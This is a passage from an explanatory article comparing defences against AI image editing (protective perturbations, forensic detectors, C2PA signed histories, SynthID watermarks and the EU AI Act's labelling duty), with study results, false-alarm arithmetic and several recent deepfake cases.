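| With tuned step sizes only | 99.0% | 100% | 20.4% | 5.0% |
| With both | 100% | 99.9% | 87.1% | 99.9% |

Using one universal pattern is far more practical than calculating a separate one for every photograph. But Huang and colleagues tested their pattern on the same four editors they had used to make it, so the table doesn't show that it would work on other editors.

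A high score also doesn't always mean the picture is obviously broken. Huang and colleagues ran the edited faces through liveness detection, software that checks whether a camera is looking at a living person. Protection cut the share of StarGAN's faces that passed with high confidence from 66% to 21%. For AGGAN, the share fell only from 66% to 56%, although the pattern was scored as successful on 99.9% of AGGAN's edits.

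Protection against diffusion editors had mixed results in tests from 2025 and 2026. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SPIN* that many earlier methods left the requested edit largely intact, while their own method spoiled 85% to 94% of edits on the two editors they tried.

### A detector trained on one generator

Detection methods examine the finished image and do not alter the original photograph. A classifier is easy to train on one generator's images, but a useful detector also has to work on images from generators that were not in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested how well a detector trained on a single type of GAN worked on images from other generators.

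Wang and colleagues trained a detector on 720,000 images, half of them real and half made by 20 versions of ProGAN, a GAN that makes pictures from random noise. Each version was trained on one category, such as cats or aeroplanes. The researchers blurred some of the detector's training images and compressed some as JPEGs, to imitate what happens to pictures online. They then tested the detector on images from 11 kinds of generator, including StarGAN.

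The main score was average precision. Calculating it means ranking all the images from most to least suspicious, noting at each fake what share of the images ranked so far are fake, and averaging those shares. Random guessing gives about 50%. The table also lists the detector's accuracy at giving yes-or-no answers, using the threshold it had learned from ProGAN.

| Source of the fakes | Average precision, no blur or JPEG in training | Average precision, 10% chance of each | Yes-or-no accuracy, 10% chance of each |
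|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| CycleGAN | 84.0% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| GauGAN (scenes from label maps) | 67.0% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Face swaps in videos | 98.2% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| SAN (enlarged photographs) | 93.6% | 70.5% | 50.5% |

The detector recognised StarGAN's output very well, although it had not been trained on StarGAN's pictures or on any dataset of faces. This is probably because the generators share a flaw. They produce pictures by enlarging small grids of features, which can leave faint repeating patterns. Wang and colleagues found such patterns in the output of most of the generators.

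The detector usually ranked the face swaps as more suspicious than real faces, but its threshold was in the wrong place, so its yes-or-no answers were little better than guessing. With the best possible threshold, its accuracy would have been 80.7%, but choosing that threshold requires examples of the new fakes.

The variety of the training pictures mattered more than their number. Training on a tenth of the data, with all 20 categories still included, lowered the average score over the 11 generators from 90.8% to 87.8%. Training on only two categories lowered it to 81.3%.

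Wang and colleagues reported that their detector did no better than chance on faces reshaped with Photoshop's warping tool, which doesn't leave a GAN's patterns. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, tested detectors across models, datasets and kinds of processing, and concluded that the detectors weren't yet robust enough for real-world use.

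### Finding edits in real photographs

An edited photograph is harder to detect than a wholly generated one, because most of what it shows is real. Older forensic software looks for local evidence, such as a seam around a pasted object. Current editing software often redraws the entire picture, which leaves no seam.

In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,950 photographs edited with Google's Nano Banana and 1,950 authentic ones. The edits covered many subjects, not only faces. The researchers measured each detector's AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random edited photograph a higher score than a random authentic one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and none of the detectors exceeded 58% as released.

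Nguyen and colleagues trained three forensic detectors on Nano Banana's edits, and the detectors scored between 98.7% and 100%. They also trained a small vision-language model, which reached 93.1%. They then tested all four on edits from other editors. The first two columns below use the same 390 source photographs.

| Detector, trained on Nano Banana's edits | Nano Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | DALL-E 2 |
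|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 94.1% | 41.2% | 47.4% |
| MVSS-Net | 100% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| PIM | 93.2% | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' model | 78.8% | 66.9% | 48.0% |

To find out what the detectors had learned, Nguyen and colleagues pasted the original pixels back over everything that had visibly changed in edited pictures. The results contained no visible edit, but Nano Banana had redrawn the remaining pixels. TruFor still distinguished these pictures from the original photographs with an AUC of 82.4%. When the researchers instead pasted only the edited parts into the untouched photographs, TruFor's AUC was 71.9%.

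TruFor mainly detects that Nano Banana has processed a picture, and is much less sensitive to whether the content has changed. It might flag a family portrait that someone only sharpened with Nano Banana, just as it would a face with added tears. The flag would still be useful for news photographs, since photojournalists have little reason to use such a tool on them.

A written explanation doesn't make a verdict more reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their model to give its reasons before its verdict, its AUC fell to 53.1%. When they gave it the reasoning from a different picture, its verdict followed that reasoning every time. A fluent account of strange shadows or blurred edges is therefore weak evidence that the model found anything.

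### How many alarms are false

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if edited pictures are rare. On the main test, the trained TruFor flagged 93.8% of the edited pictures and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the authentic ones. Suppose a platform uses it to scan 10,000 pictures, of which one in a hundred is edited:

| | Edited | Authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 356 | 450 |
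| Not flagged | 6 | 9,544 | 9,550 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 79% of the alarms are false. In general, if p is the share of edited pictures, t the share of those that the detector flags and f the share of authentic pictures that it flags, then

$$\text{false share of alarms} = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

For only half of its alarms to be false, TruFor would have to flag less than about 0.95% of authentic pictures. It would do worse with an unfamiliar editing model. The trained forensic detectors flagged between 2% and 43% of Qwen's edits, and even at 43%, with the same rate of false alarms, 89% of the alarms would be false.

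MVSS-Net made no mistakes on the main test, but the test included only 1,950 authentic pictures, so its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.15%. At that rate, it would raise 15 false alarms among the 10,000 pictures, which would be 13% of all alarms if every edit came from Nano Banana.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a journalist checking one disputed photograph. If half of disputed pictures are edited, under 4% of TruFor's alarms would be false. The test of the White House's arrest photograph was a check of this kind, and the detection software's result matched the other evidence. But if a platform automatically deleted every picture the same software flagged, most of the deleted pictures could be unedited.

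### Signed edit histories

Provenance methods record where a picture came from, so that nobody has to infer it from the pixels. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed history to the file:

1. The program computes a *hash* of the image, a short code that changes if even one pixel does.
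2. It writes down what it did, such as taking the photograph or changing part of it with an AI tool, and refers to any earlier version it started from.
3. It signs the hash and these statements with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer, the software company or a news organisation.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the statements since then, the check fails.

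A valid signature proves that the key holder made the signed statements about this exact picture, but not that the statements are true or that the scene was real. A camera that signs its photographs could, for example, photograph a fake picture on a screen.

The history is also easy to lose. It is usually stored as extra data in the file, and many websites remove such data when someone uploads a picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the history. A missing history is therefore weak evidence that a photograph was edited, because most authentic photographs online don't have one either.

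### Watermarks in the pixels

An invisible watermark such as SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023, is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the mark also survives cropping and ordinary photo editing. It has to be much sturdier than the hidden signals that cycle training produces, which JPEG compression can destroy.

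In July 2026, the SynthID watermark helped expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Fact-checkers at Snopes found the watermark even though people had taken screenshots of the picture on several platforms, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*. OpenAI had adopted SynthID two months earlier.

SynthID works only if the maker of a tool takes part. On 7 October 2026, Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone can check a picture. Novak notes, however, that the site recognises only output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. A picture without a mark may be authentic, or it may come from any other tool, including Photoshop's older functions or xAI's Grok.

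Detecting a watermark doesn't show what an editor changed. Novak tested Gemini on an entirely AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the purple McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini wrongly described it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added. The watermark correctly showed that AI was involved, but the rest of Gemini's answer was a guess.

Detectors can also raise false alarms. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The labels may still have been correct, because a phone or an app can apply AI without its owner noticing, but a politician has no easy way to disprove such a label.

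A watermark can be much stronger evidence when other evidence supports it. In October 2026, Trump posted a before-and-after comparison of a restored White House column. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), Google's tool labelled one picture as made or edited with OpenAI's technology. Reddit users separately noticed that the "after" picture had a different number of steps on each side of the column, and that neither number matched the "before" picture.

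### The EU's labelling duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on realistic AI content. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the duty applies to systems in every risk category. The EU postponed many of the Act's other rules, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* describes this one as largely untouched.

The article requires companies that provide image generators and editors to mark the output in a form that software can detect. A watermark or a signed history is the obvious choice. Businesses and public bodies that use such tools to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial. For obvious satire and art, a less intrusive notice is enough.

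FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Content published before August does not need to be labelled retroactively. The duty to tell viewers covers only deployers, as does the ban on using AI for sexualised edits. For private users' pictures, the law therefore relies on the mark added by the tool's maker.

Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the picture are exempt. This exception makes sense for cropping and adjusting brightness, but it may be hard to apply to the editing software of 2026. A company might regard blurring a background as standard editing, yet Naomi Bowman found that ChatGPT had redrawn her face while blurring the background.

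### Who has to act, and when

| Defence | Who must act | When | Case where it would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Whoever publishes the photograph | Before publication | DeepNude |
| Detector | A platform, journalist or viewer | After the edit appears | The White House arrest photograph |
| Signed history | Makers of cameras and software, and every website that passes the file on | When someone takes or edits the picture | The retouched newsletter photograph |
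| Watermark | The toolmaker | When the tool makes the picture | The McConnell hoax |

DeepNude is the most favorable case for perturbations, because it was a single model that researchers could have downloaded, studied and designed a pattern against. Ruiz and colleagues' 100% result against pix2pixHD, a close relative of DeepNude's pix2pix, is encouraging, though they got it on street scenes. A woman would still have had to protect every photograph before posting it, and she couldn't have protected photographs that other people took of her.

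That also rules out perturbations for the arrest photograph, because Noem published the original and Levy Armstrong had no chance to alter it. A signed history on Noem's version would have helped people quickly establish which picture was the original, if X had preserved that history. A reliable watermark check could have shown that AI had been used, but not that the tears were false.

Signed histories are better suited to cases like Rhiannon Morgan's newsletter photograph, where it is unclear who or what smoothed her skin. A complete history would have listed each program that altered the picture. It would also give a politician whose real photograph is wrongly flagged a stronger defence than a denial.

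Detectors and labels would have done very little for the women whose photographs Grok edited, because viewers already knew the pictures were fake. A watermark might have helped other websites find and remove copies. Only perturbations could have stopped the edits, but they would have had to work against a private model that xAI could change at any time, and on photographs that some of the women had posted years earlier.
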